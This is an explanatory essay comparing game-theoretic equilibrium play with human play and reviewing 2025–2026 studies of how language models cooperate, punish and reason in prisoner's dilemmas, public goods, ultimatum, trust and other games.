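# Whether deployed AI agents should play like humans or like equilibrium maximizers

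## Games, equilibrium and how people play

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or an organization, their principal, with little step-by-step instruction. Some tasks involve other parties with their own interests, as when an agent haggles over a price, trades in a market or divides computing time with other users. These parties may be people or other agents. On one view, an agent should treat them roughly as people would, caring about fairness and returning favours, because this makes it a safer partner and a better predictor of people. On the other, it should maximize its payoff, following game theory, because this makes it more predictable and harder to exploit.

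An agent has $10 to divide with a stranger it will never meet again. It offers a whole number of dollars, which the stranger can accept or refuse. If the stranger refuses, both get nothing. An agent that follows game theory offers $1, because a stranger who cares only about money will prefer $1 to nothing. An agent that plays as people do offers $4 or $5. The $1 offer earns $9 and is clearly the better choice when the stranger is another program that cares only about money, but it usually earns nothing when the stranger is a person, because most people refuse a share that small.

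*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes an agent that Kraus's group built to negotiate with people over a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. In preliminary trials, the agent followed the strategy that game theory prescribed. Its proposals did not change over time, so it never compromised. The people grew frustrated, and the talks often ended without an agreement.

### Games and equilibria

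In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do in each situation that could arise. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own.

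In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-player poker. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. Splitting the $10 is general-sum because a refusal costs both players money. Most of the dealings people would hand to an agent are also general-sum.

When players move in turn, theorists solve the game by backward induction. They work out what the last player would do, then what the player before would do in anticipation. In the $10 example, the stranger moves last and gains from accepting any positive amount. The agent foresees this and offers the minimum.

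The game has several Nash equilibria, and backward induction selects among them. Suppose the stranger plans to refuse anything below $4 and the agent offers exactly $4. Neither gains by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat to turn down $3, and a stranger who cared only about money would not carry out that threat once offered $3. Backward induction removes equilibria that depend on such threats. It leaves a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are still in equilibrium from every point of the game onward. This is what economists usually mean by "the" equilibrium of a game with turns.

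Equilibrium-style play means choosing the action that the equilibrium prescribes for players who care only about their own payoff. A payoff maximizer chooses the action it expects will earn it the most. The two coincide only if the other players also play the equilibrium. For example, an agent that offers $4 only because it knows strangers refuse $1 is maximizing its payoff but departing from equilibrium-style play. Human-like play means play that shares people's concern for fairness, their reciprocity (answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection) or their errors.

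### Four games and the human record

Economists call the $10 problem the ultimatum game. The proposer makes the offer, and the responder accepts or rejects it. Researchers have studied three other games in the laboratory for just as long.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. This makes it a dominant strategy, meaning the best response to anything the other player might do. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. A game with this structure, where each player gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect,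 is called a social dilemma.

The public goods game is a social dilemma for groups. In a version from *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, each of ten players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. A player who contributes c tokens earns

20 − c + 0.3 × (all contributions together)

A player who puts a token in the pot gets back only 0.3 tokens, so a player who cares only about their own payoff contributes nothing. But each of the ten players receives 0.3, so the group gets 3 tokens for every one contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 60 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider among nine full contributors ends with 74.

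The trust game has two stages. First, a sender receives some money ($10 in the original experiment) and can send any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver can then return any part of the tripled sum, or none. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) explains that, by backward induction, a selfish receiver keeps everything, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing.

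There is a large body of human data on all these games. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups, and *Aging and wisdom*, a review of economic decisions across the lifespan, gives the average contribution. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and *The determinants of trust*, a study of representative samples in six countries, gives the average amount sent. The figure for the prisoner's dilemma is less well sourced. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) uses it as the human benchmark for a language model.

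| Game | Equilibrium prediction | What people do on average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Nobody cooperates | About 37% cooperate | Brookins and DeBacker |
| Ultimatum game | Smallest possible offer, accepted | Offer 40.4%; responders reject 16.2% of offers | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Public goods game | Contribute nothing | Contribute 37.7% of the endowment | Zelmer, as given in *Aging and wisdom* |
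| Trust game | Send nothing, return nothing | Send 50% of the endowment | Johnson and Mislin, as given in *The determinants of trust* |

The 37% looks about right for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, at least among students. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a game with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, which are nearly in the same proportions. Among students at Nottingham, 38% cooperated, as did 40% and 53% in two samples of online workers. The figure does not carry over reliably to other payoffs, since cooperation ranged from 37% to 77% across fifteen dilemmas in the same group's preliminary experiment.

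Researchers dispute what drives that variation. In *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 dilemma experiments, Mengel (2018) found that the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games was risk, meaning how much a cooperator loses when the other player defects. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data and found that the effect of risk was no longer significant once they kept only games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, though this left a small sample of 36 games. In their own experiments, the most robust result was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection.

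Results also vary around the other averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite a mean ultimatum offer of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and one of 51% among 11 in Japan. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest stakes in their data and the largest, which were worth 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head. In the six-country study, people sent 60% in the trust game and returned 34% of what was available to them. Only 5% of senders made the equilibrium choice of sending nothing.

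### Preferences or mistakes

One explanation of the gap is that people have social preferences: they care about other players' payoffs or intentions as well as their own payoff. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put a simple version into a formula in 1999. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β measures how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is between 0 and 1. A player with both at zero is selfish.

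Suppose a responder with α = 0.5 is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 and the proposer gets $8, so her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she refuses, both get nothing and there is no inequality, so her utility is 0. She therefore refuses, which costs her $2 but is not an error, because refusing gives her higher utility. She accepts an offer of $3, which has utility 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and her break-even point is $2.50. In general, such a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which rises with α but never reaches one half.

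The same formula changes the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, an outcome worth 5 − 5β to the defector, while mutual cooperation is worth 3. If β is above 0.4, the player does best to cooperate with a cooperator but still does best to defect against a defector. This describes a conditional cooperator, who contributes if the others do and stops if they stop. When both players have these utilities, the game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

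The rival explanation is error. Perhaps people want what the selfish model assumes and simply choose badly some of the time. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey turned this idea into the quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better actions more often but make errors, and expect others to do the same. In its usual logit form the probability of an action a is

P(a) = e^(λ·u(a)) / Σ e^(λ·u(b))

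where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision parameter λ sets how sharply choice follows payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer, and costly mistakes vanish sooner than cheap ones. The value of λ has meaning only relative to the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

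For the prisoner's dilemma the model comes down to one equation. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p. Because both players err at the same rate and know it, p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 + p)))

Solving this for several values of λ gives the path from random play to equilibrium:

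| λ | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 37% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | under 1% |

At λ = 0.4, players who are entirely selfish but make mistakes cooperate 37% of the time, the same as the human average. So we can't conclude from that average alone that people are fair-minded.

Selfish players' mistakes alone cannot explain some other data. In this model, a selfish player always chooses the better-paying action more often than the worse one. Defection always pays better in a dilemma, so cooperation can approach 50% but never exceed it, however often players make mistakes. Gächter and colleagues found higher rates several times, up to 64% among the online workers and 77% in the preliminary experiment, though the Nottingham students stayed below 50% in the eight main games. In ultimatum games, accepting any positive offer pays more than refusing it, so selfish mistakes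 alone should lead fewer than half of responders to refuse. Yet *Social preferences across different populations*, which pools ultimatum and dictator experiments, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

Some early generosity may, however, be an error by players who do not yet understand the game. Experienced participants contribute less in Zelmer's public goods data, and experienced proposers offer less in the ultimatum data. But people may also give less with experience because they learn that their partners are less generous than they had hoped.

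Inequity aversion alone does not explain all the results either. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which the economist James Cox compared the trust game with two altered versions. In one, the receiver could return nothing, so the sender could only give money away. Senders gave $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the real trust game. In the other, the experimenter gave both players the sums that earlier senders' choices had produced, and the receiver then decided how much to pass back. Receivers passed back $2.06, compared with $4.94 when a sender had chosen to trust them. The division of money was the same in both cases, and only the sender's intention differed. Reciprocity can explain this difference, but the Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot because it does not include intentions.

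### Aims, expectations and errors

The two explanations are compatible, since putting the Fehr-Schmidt utility into the logit formula gives a player who is both fair-minded and fallible. With λ = 1, the responder with α = 0.5 refuses $2 about 73% of the time and $4 about 5% of the time. A selfish responder with the same λ refuses $2 about 12% of the time.

This points to a problem with the two designs from the opening. Each combines at least three properties that don't have to go together: what the agent wants, what it expects of others, and how often it errs. The human-like agent has some concern for fairness, a rough sense of how other people behave, and a tendency to make frequent mistakes. The equilibrium maximizer is selfish, expects everyone else to be selfish and error-free, and makes no mistakes itself.

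The word "rational" is ambiguous in the same way. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of how the field uses the term, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) note that a rational decision can mean the one closest to what a human would make or the one with the best outcome. They also describe bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's account of how people settle for the first option that is good enough because their time, knowledge and computing power are limited. Simon's account describes how people search for an answer but doesn't specify whether they are looking for money or a fair split.

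Pairing different proposers with the fallible, fair-minded responders just described (α = 0.5, λ = 1) shows that a proposer can have one of these properties without another. Each proposer can offer between $1 and $5. The responders accept offers of $1 about 5% of the time, $2 27%, $3 73%, $4 95% and $5 99%.

| What the proposer wants | What it expects | Errors | Offer | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
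| Money only | Any offer succeeds | None | $1 | $0.43 |
| Money only | The true acceptance rates | None | $4 | $5.72 |
| Money, but dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | The true acceptance rates | None | $5 | $4.97 |
| Money only | The true acceptance rates | λ = 1 | $3.93 on average | $5.32 |

The proposers who offer $1 and $4 without error have the same aims. Correct expectations alone raise the offer from the equilibrium minimum to roughly the human average. The selfish proposer who errs also offers close to that average, at 39% of the pie against 40.4% in the human data. The parameters are only illustrative, but they show that a generous offer is weak evidence about the motive behind it. The same uncertainty applies to human proposers, whose offers, according to Oosterbeek and colleagues, reflect both a taste for fairness and the anticipation that small offers may be rejected.

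The fair proposer in the table makes no errors. It offers $5 because it prefers an equal split, and it would still offer $5 if it believed that responders would accept any offer. A designer can therefore make an agent fair without copying human mistakes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who makes no errors defects whatever it believes, because defection is dominant, but a fair-minded player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, cooperating is worth 5.5p − 2.5 and defecting 1 + p, where p is now the chance the player gives to the other's cooperating. The player does better by cooperating only if p exceeds about 78%. If told that 37% of people cooperate, it will defect, and its behavior will look the same as a selfish player's. Gächter and colleagues asked their participants how likely the other player was to cooperate. As one would expect,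 each extra ten percentage points of expected cooperation went with about four to six more points of actual cooperation. Part of this link may arise because people who already mean to cooperate assume that others are like them.

Kraus and her colleagues have several times built agents that combine selfish aims with a realistic view of people. In one negotiation game, where players could first reveal private information and then bargain for two rounds, they compared an equilibrium agent with SIGAL, an agent that used machine learning to predict how people make and respond to offers. The equilibrium agent made very selfish offers in the last round, and people rejected most of them. It earned less than people did in the same role, while SIGAL earned more than both. SIGAL did this by finding offers that were good for people and required it to give up little.

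Modeling people better does not always leave them better off. NegoChat, a later agent from the same group, negotiates in a chat window and takes up one issue at a time because people do. It reached better deals for itself than its predecessor did, and in less time, but the people who faced it scored lower on average than those who had faced the predecessor. Kraus does not consider this a fault, since the goal was the agent's own score, but adds that later agents could use other strategies to raise the two sides' combined welfare.

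## How language models play compared with people and with equilibrium

Most AI agents now run on language models, so their play depends partly on how those models already play. In 2025, two groups of researchers reported that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. Experiments from 2026 show that models with better reasoning play closer to equilibrium in some games but not in others, so improvements in reasoning may change how agents play in some games, whatever their designers want.

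### Reasoning and selfishness in 2025

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares four models without explicit reasoning with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Each model played each of six one-shot games 100 times. Three of the games test cooperation: the prisoner's dilemma, a four-player public goods game in which the group project doubles contributions, and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing in any of these three games.

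| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

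In the two social dilemmas, the OpenAI and Google models fit the idea of a drift well. The others fit it less well. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, and Claude kept cooperating even with reasoning.

In the dictator game, by contrast, reasoning moved all four models closer to people. Each reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but none came near the equilibrium gift of zero. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses an average gift of about 28% as its human benchmark.

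The other three games measure how willing a player is to pay to punish. A selfish player never does, because punishing costs money and earns none. After seeing one player wrong another, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of trials, o1 in 59%, and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o would accept a share as low as about 10% and o1 about 7%, which puts both closer to equilibrium than most people, who refuse 20%. DeepSeek-R1 held out for 22%, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V3, so the reasoning model was further from equilibrium in that pair.

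Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason more. In the public goods game, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% when prompted to reason through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58%. This is better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of two models, because the model stays the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Such a step gives the model a goal as well as improving its calculation.

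The second 2025 study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used a longer game and let the models enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own common pool. The pool multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If everybody contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round. If everybody kept everything, each would earn 40.

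Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 94% of its tokens, and three other conventional models contributed between 69% and 74%. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 27% (o1-mini) and 63% (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting). In the human experiment that the group adapted, people contributed about 92%. The conventional models therefore cooperated more than the reasoning models and came closer to people's contributions, but by different means. People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

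The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning makes models free-ride. It contributed 46% at its low reasoning setting, 55% at medium and 63% at high, though the high figure comes from a single run. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then to 37.0, which is less than the 40 that a group of complete free riders would earn. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss must come from punishment, which destroyed about 10 tokens per agent per round at the high setting. Neither a selfish player nor a successful human group would play this way.

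The model o1-mini behaved most like a textbook free rider, and its contributions fell to zero over the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents in groups where it grew.

### Differences between developers and versions

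In April 2026, Affonso published a much larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The options had neutral names such as J and F so that a model could not pick one because its name sounded nicer.

In games of competition and coordination, the models played much alike. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for their coordination rates and 0.11 for their strategic depth scores. In some of these games, they also played close to what theory prescribes. For example, they bid roughly what the item was worth to them in a Vickrey auction, which is a dominant strategy because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Agreement between models is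 weaker evidence than closeness to a benchmark, because all 25 models could be wrong in the same way.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It fell with each new version of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). But among Google's Flash models it rose, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). A company that replaced one version with the next could therefore get an agent that treated its business partners quite differently, without having asked for that change.

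The OpenAI decline is mainly among small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. That figure is less certain than the others because Affonso ran only one trial per combination for the nine frontier models, which included GPT-5.4 and all of Anthropic's best, but five trials per pairing for the 16 mostly small models. The frontier models faced only fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the other 16 also played each other. Many models cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so the difference in opponents may explain part of any gap between small and frontier models.

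Affonso's study also tested two models with extended thinking both on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rates were 39.3% and 39.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it. For these two models and Claude 3.7 in Li and Shirado's experiment, switching on built-in reasoning changed cooperation by no more than six percentage points. The large drops came from comparing models such as GPT-4o and o1, which differ in more than reasoning, and from prompts that made a conventional model work in steps. Affonso's models usually wrote some text before choosing even with thinking off, so that study compares shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

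de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, reached a similar result in October 2026 with a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Three older models without reasoning cooperated between 43% (GPT-4o) and 57% (Claude 3.5) of the time. Three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated between 52% and 57%. The two groups also differ in size, training data and safety training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But a general drift toward defection should have shown up as a fall, and there was none.

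### The last round

The findings differ partly because Li and Shirado's main comparisons used one-shot games, while both Affonso and de Melo and colleagues used repeated ones. Repetition changes which strategies earn the most, but backward induction still prescribes defection throughout a dilemma with a known last round. Selfish players defect in that round because nothing follows it, so cooperating in the round before can't earn a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

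That reasoning holds only if the other player follows it too. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the totals over ten rounds are:

| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Cooperate in every round | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

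A payoff maximizer who knows the opponent chooses the last of these. It cooperates in 90% of rounds without caring about the opponent. The equilibrium player earns less than half as much.

The models Affonso tested show all three patterns. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about 99% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a final round.

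The Claude figure looks like a gradual loss of cooperation, but it may not be one. Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
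| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

At its usual rates of cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Several of its scripted opponents defect often or always, so it may have cooperated to the end with those that were still cooperating.

Affonso sorts these profiles into four types. Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, return cooperation and occasionally forgive. Grudge-holders, such as the Gemini 3 models, return cooperation and almost never forgive. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, hardly respond to the opponent. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model of the fourth type, cooperates more with opponents who have just defected, which no known strategy recommends and which an opponent could exploit. The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less clear than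 the one between models that respond to the opponent and models that don't. GPT-4.1, for example, forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

de Melo and colleagues found the same kinds of endings, but not always in the same models. Against a generous opponent, one that always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 depended on what the prompt said about the opponent's reputation. If the reputation was good, it always cooperated, although Gemini 3 Pro never did so in Affonso's last rounds. A reputation in the prompt was apparently enough to override a pattern that had looked like a fixed trait.

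An opponent who knows which model it faces could use this. It might defect one round early against GPT-5.2, while against Claude it could cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last without Claude ever defecting.

### The same model in another experiment

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their behavior often varies more from study to study than from model to model within a study.

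| Model | More cooperative result | Less cooperative result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cooperates in 96% of one-shot dilemmas (Li and Shirado) | Cooperates 8% of the time (Affonso) |
| GPT-4o | Cooperates in 95% of one-shot dilemmas (Li and Shirado) | Cooperates in 43% of rounds (de Melo and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributes 72% of its tokens (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Contributes in 23% of one-shot games (Li and Shirado) |
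| Llama 3.3 70B | Contributes 94% of its tokens (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Cooperates 14% of the time after cooperation (Affonso) |

Some of these gaps make sense given the opponents and the rules. Half of GPT-4o's opponents in the 43% result played an extortionate strategy, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking the larger share. Defecting often against such an opponent is hardly surprising. Llama 3.3 70B's 94% came from a game where other players could reward it for contributing. But the experiments also differ in wording, and controlled tests show that wording alone can produce gaps this large.

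Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. When the prompt asked only for an action, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba cooperated in every round of every run. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square without changing the incentives, cooperation fell to 52% for the Llama model and to 36% and 47% for the Qwen models. Removing a sentence that told the models what the equilibrium was made almost no difference.

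They also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to see where the word had its effect. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and researchers can measure which action each layer favors. About the first three quarters of the layers favored defection. The measured probability of cooperation then rose to 95%, before falling to 39% at the final layer. This late rise appeared whenever the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but not when they were called Circle and Square. The researchers could set the probability of cooperation anywhere from zero to 92.5% by fixing a single internal quantity at one layer.

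Of the three models examined in one study, Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, at 82%, yet it defected almost every time when prompted to reason step by step. This result doesn't support the study's view that the size of the last layer's correction explains which models cooperate when reasoning step by step.

That step-by-step prompt had a large effect on the big models. It took Llama-3-70B from full cooperation to almost none, and the two Qwen models to average cooperation rates of roughly 22% and 15%. A different prompt, which let the models reason privately before choosing an action, left the three cooperating roughly 40 to 70% of the time, with large differences between runs.

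Bin Tareaf varied the prompt more systematically, with twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to 32 billion parameters. Changing the prompt's content, for instance by giving the models a selfish personality or asking them to reason in steps, shifted behavior significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut cooperation by 99 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Presenting the same information in a different form had an effect less often, in 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of those shifts were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

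It is harder to tell how much comes from training, because developers publish little about it. Affonso finds that which company developed a model predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does, and suspects that the cause lies in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to behave. The swings within OpenAI and Google show that the cause, whatever it is, can change quickly within one company.

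With open-weight models, researchers can compare a base model, which has only been trained to continue text, with the version tuned to follow instructions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared the two for Qwen2.5 models in a ten-round public goods game. In the second half of the game, the tuned versions contributed more than the base versions, by about 8% of the possible range. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that a base model already showed the late swing toward cooperation. Much of the cooperation in these models seems to come from the text the base models were trained on, and tuning increases or reduces it.

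No experiment has varied reasoning, wording, opponents and training together, but the effects measured separately differ in size. Switching on built-in reasoning shifted cooperation by at most six points in three models. A new model version shifted it by 20 to 30 points or more, and changing labels or the order of options shifted it by about as much or more. The 2025 finding that reasoning models defect holds for the models and prompts tested, but reasoning itself explains less of the defection than the two papers' titles suggest.

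### Games in which play has moved toward equilibrium

Reasoning models clearly do play closer to the equilibrium in some games. The simplest is the harmony game, in which cooperating is a dominant strategy, so selfish and fair players would both cooperate. De Melo and colleagues used it to check whether models respond to the payoffs or just to a game that looks like a dilemma. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they copied an uncooperative opponent even though this cost them money. The reasoning models cooperated every time. They still cooperated more than the older models when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so some of the improvement probably comes from training rather than from reasoning during the game.

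In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (September 2026), Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea covered a wider range of games. They used all 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. They compared three conventional open-weight models with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. In games that players can solve by ruling out bad actions, GPT-OSS almost always chose the equilibrium action, even when that took several steps. The conventional models did worse as games became more complex, to nearly the same degree as people do.

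In Ferraz and colleagues' coordination games, which have two equilibria, better reasoning also brought play closer to human play. Paired copies of GPT-OSS, the reasoning model, coordinated in 44 to 56% of cases, compared with 47 to 53% for people and 17 to 33% for the conventional models. Both GPT-OSS and people leaned toward the equilibrium that was better for both players.

In the beauty contest, a guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero, because any higher average would give players a reason to go lower. People first guess around 37. Teo cites an experiment in which frontier models guessed about 18, roughly halfway between people and equilibrium. That guess is too low against people, since two thirds of 37 is about 25.

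The trend is different in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time, which wins a third of the rounds on average against anyone. Models fail to randomize properly, but the best ones have become good at beating predictable opponents. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models against a bot that repeated its move after a loss and changed it in a fixed way after a win. People won about six more rounds than the bot on average. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, though, won 20 fewer than the bot, and o1 won 6 fewer.

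The next generation of models did much better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had models play 300-round games against the same 15 bots that 411 people had faced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the bots with fixed habits, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. To find out why, the researchers used an AI system to write short programs that predict each player's next move. The program that best described people while staying simple tracked how often the opponent played each move. The programs for the Gemini models tracked which move followed which, and the one for GPT-5.1 used a still more detailed record. Assuming equilibrium play predicted both people and models badly, and these models behave more like payoff maximizers that study their opponent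 than like equilibrium players.

The evidence so far, then, looks like this:

| Kind of game | What newer or reasoning models do | Drift to equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Games solvable by ruling out bad actions | Choose the equilibrium action almost always | Yes |
| One-shot social dilemmas | OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek reasoning models of 2025 mostly defect; Claude 3.7 cooperates | In some models |
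| Repeated social dilemmas | Mostly return cooperation; last-round play varies by model | No general drift |
| Dictator game and costly punishment | Give and punish less in most cases, but far more than zero | Partial |
| Rock-paper-scissors against bots | Exploit the bots' habits | No |

All of this applies to models up to early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have released newer models since. Cooperation changed a lot between earlier versions, so the newer models may not play the same way.

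### Why a model can be far from both

Some language models play further from equilibrium than people do. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium players never cooperate, and average cooperation in human studies lies between 20% and 50%. Of the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's results, ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and two cooperated 7% of the time or less, so none fell within the human range.

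A model can depart from equilibrium for reasons unrelated to fairness or human error, such as a word in the prompt or the order of two options. When it does, there is no reason to expect it to play as people do.

Language models can start a repeated game like people and then diverge from them. In public goods games, people typically start by contributing about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go on. Eight of eleven models in Bin Tareaf's study also started near half, so they would have looked human-like in a one-shot test. By the tenth round, none was near the human level. Seven had increased their contributions, three hadn't changed them, and only one had reduced them. In Teo's study, contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the models didn't give less in the final round even when they were told it was the last. They did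 cooperate more when the game had no fixed end, as people do. Teo concludes that the models recall what is usual for a type of game rather than working out what to do from the round they are in.

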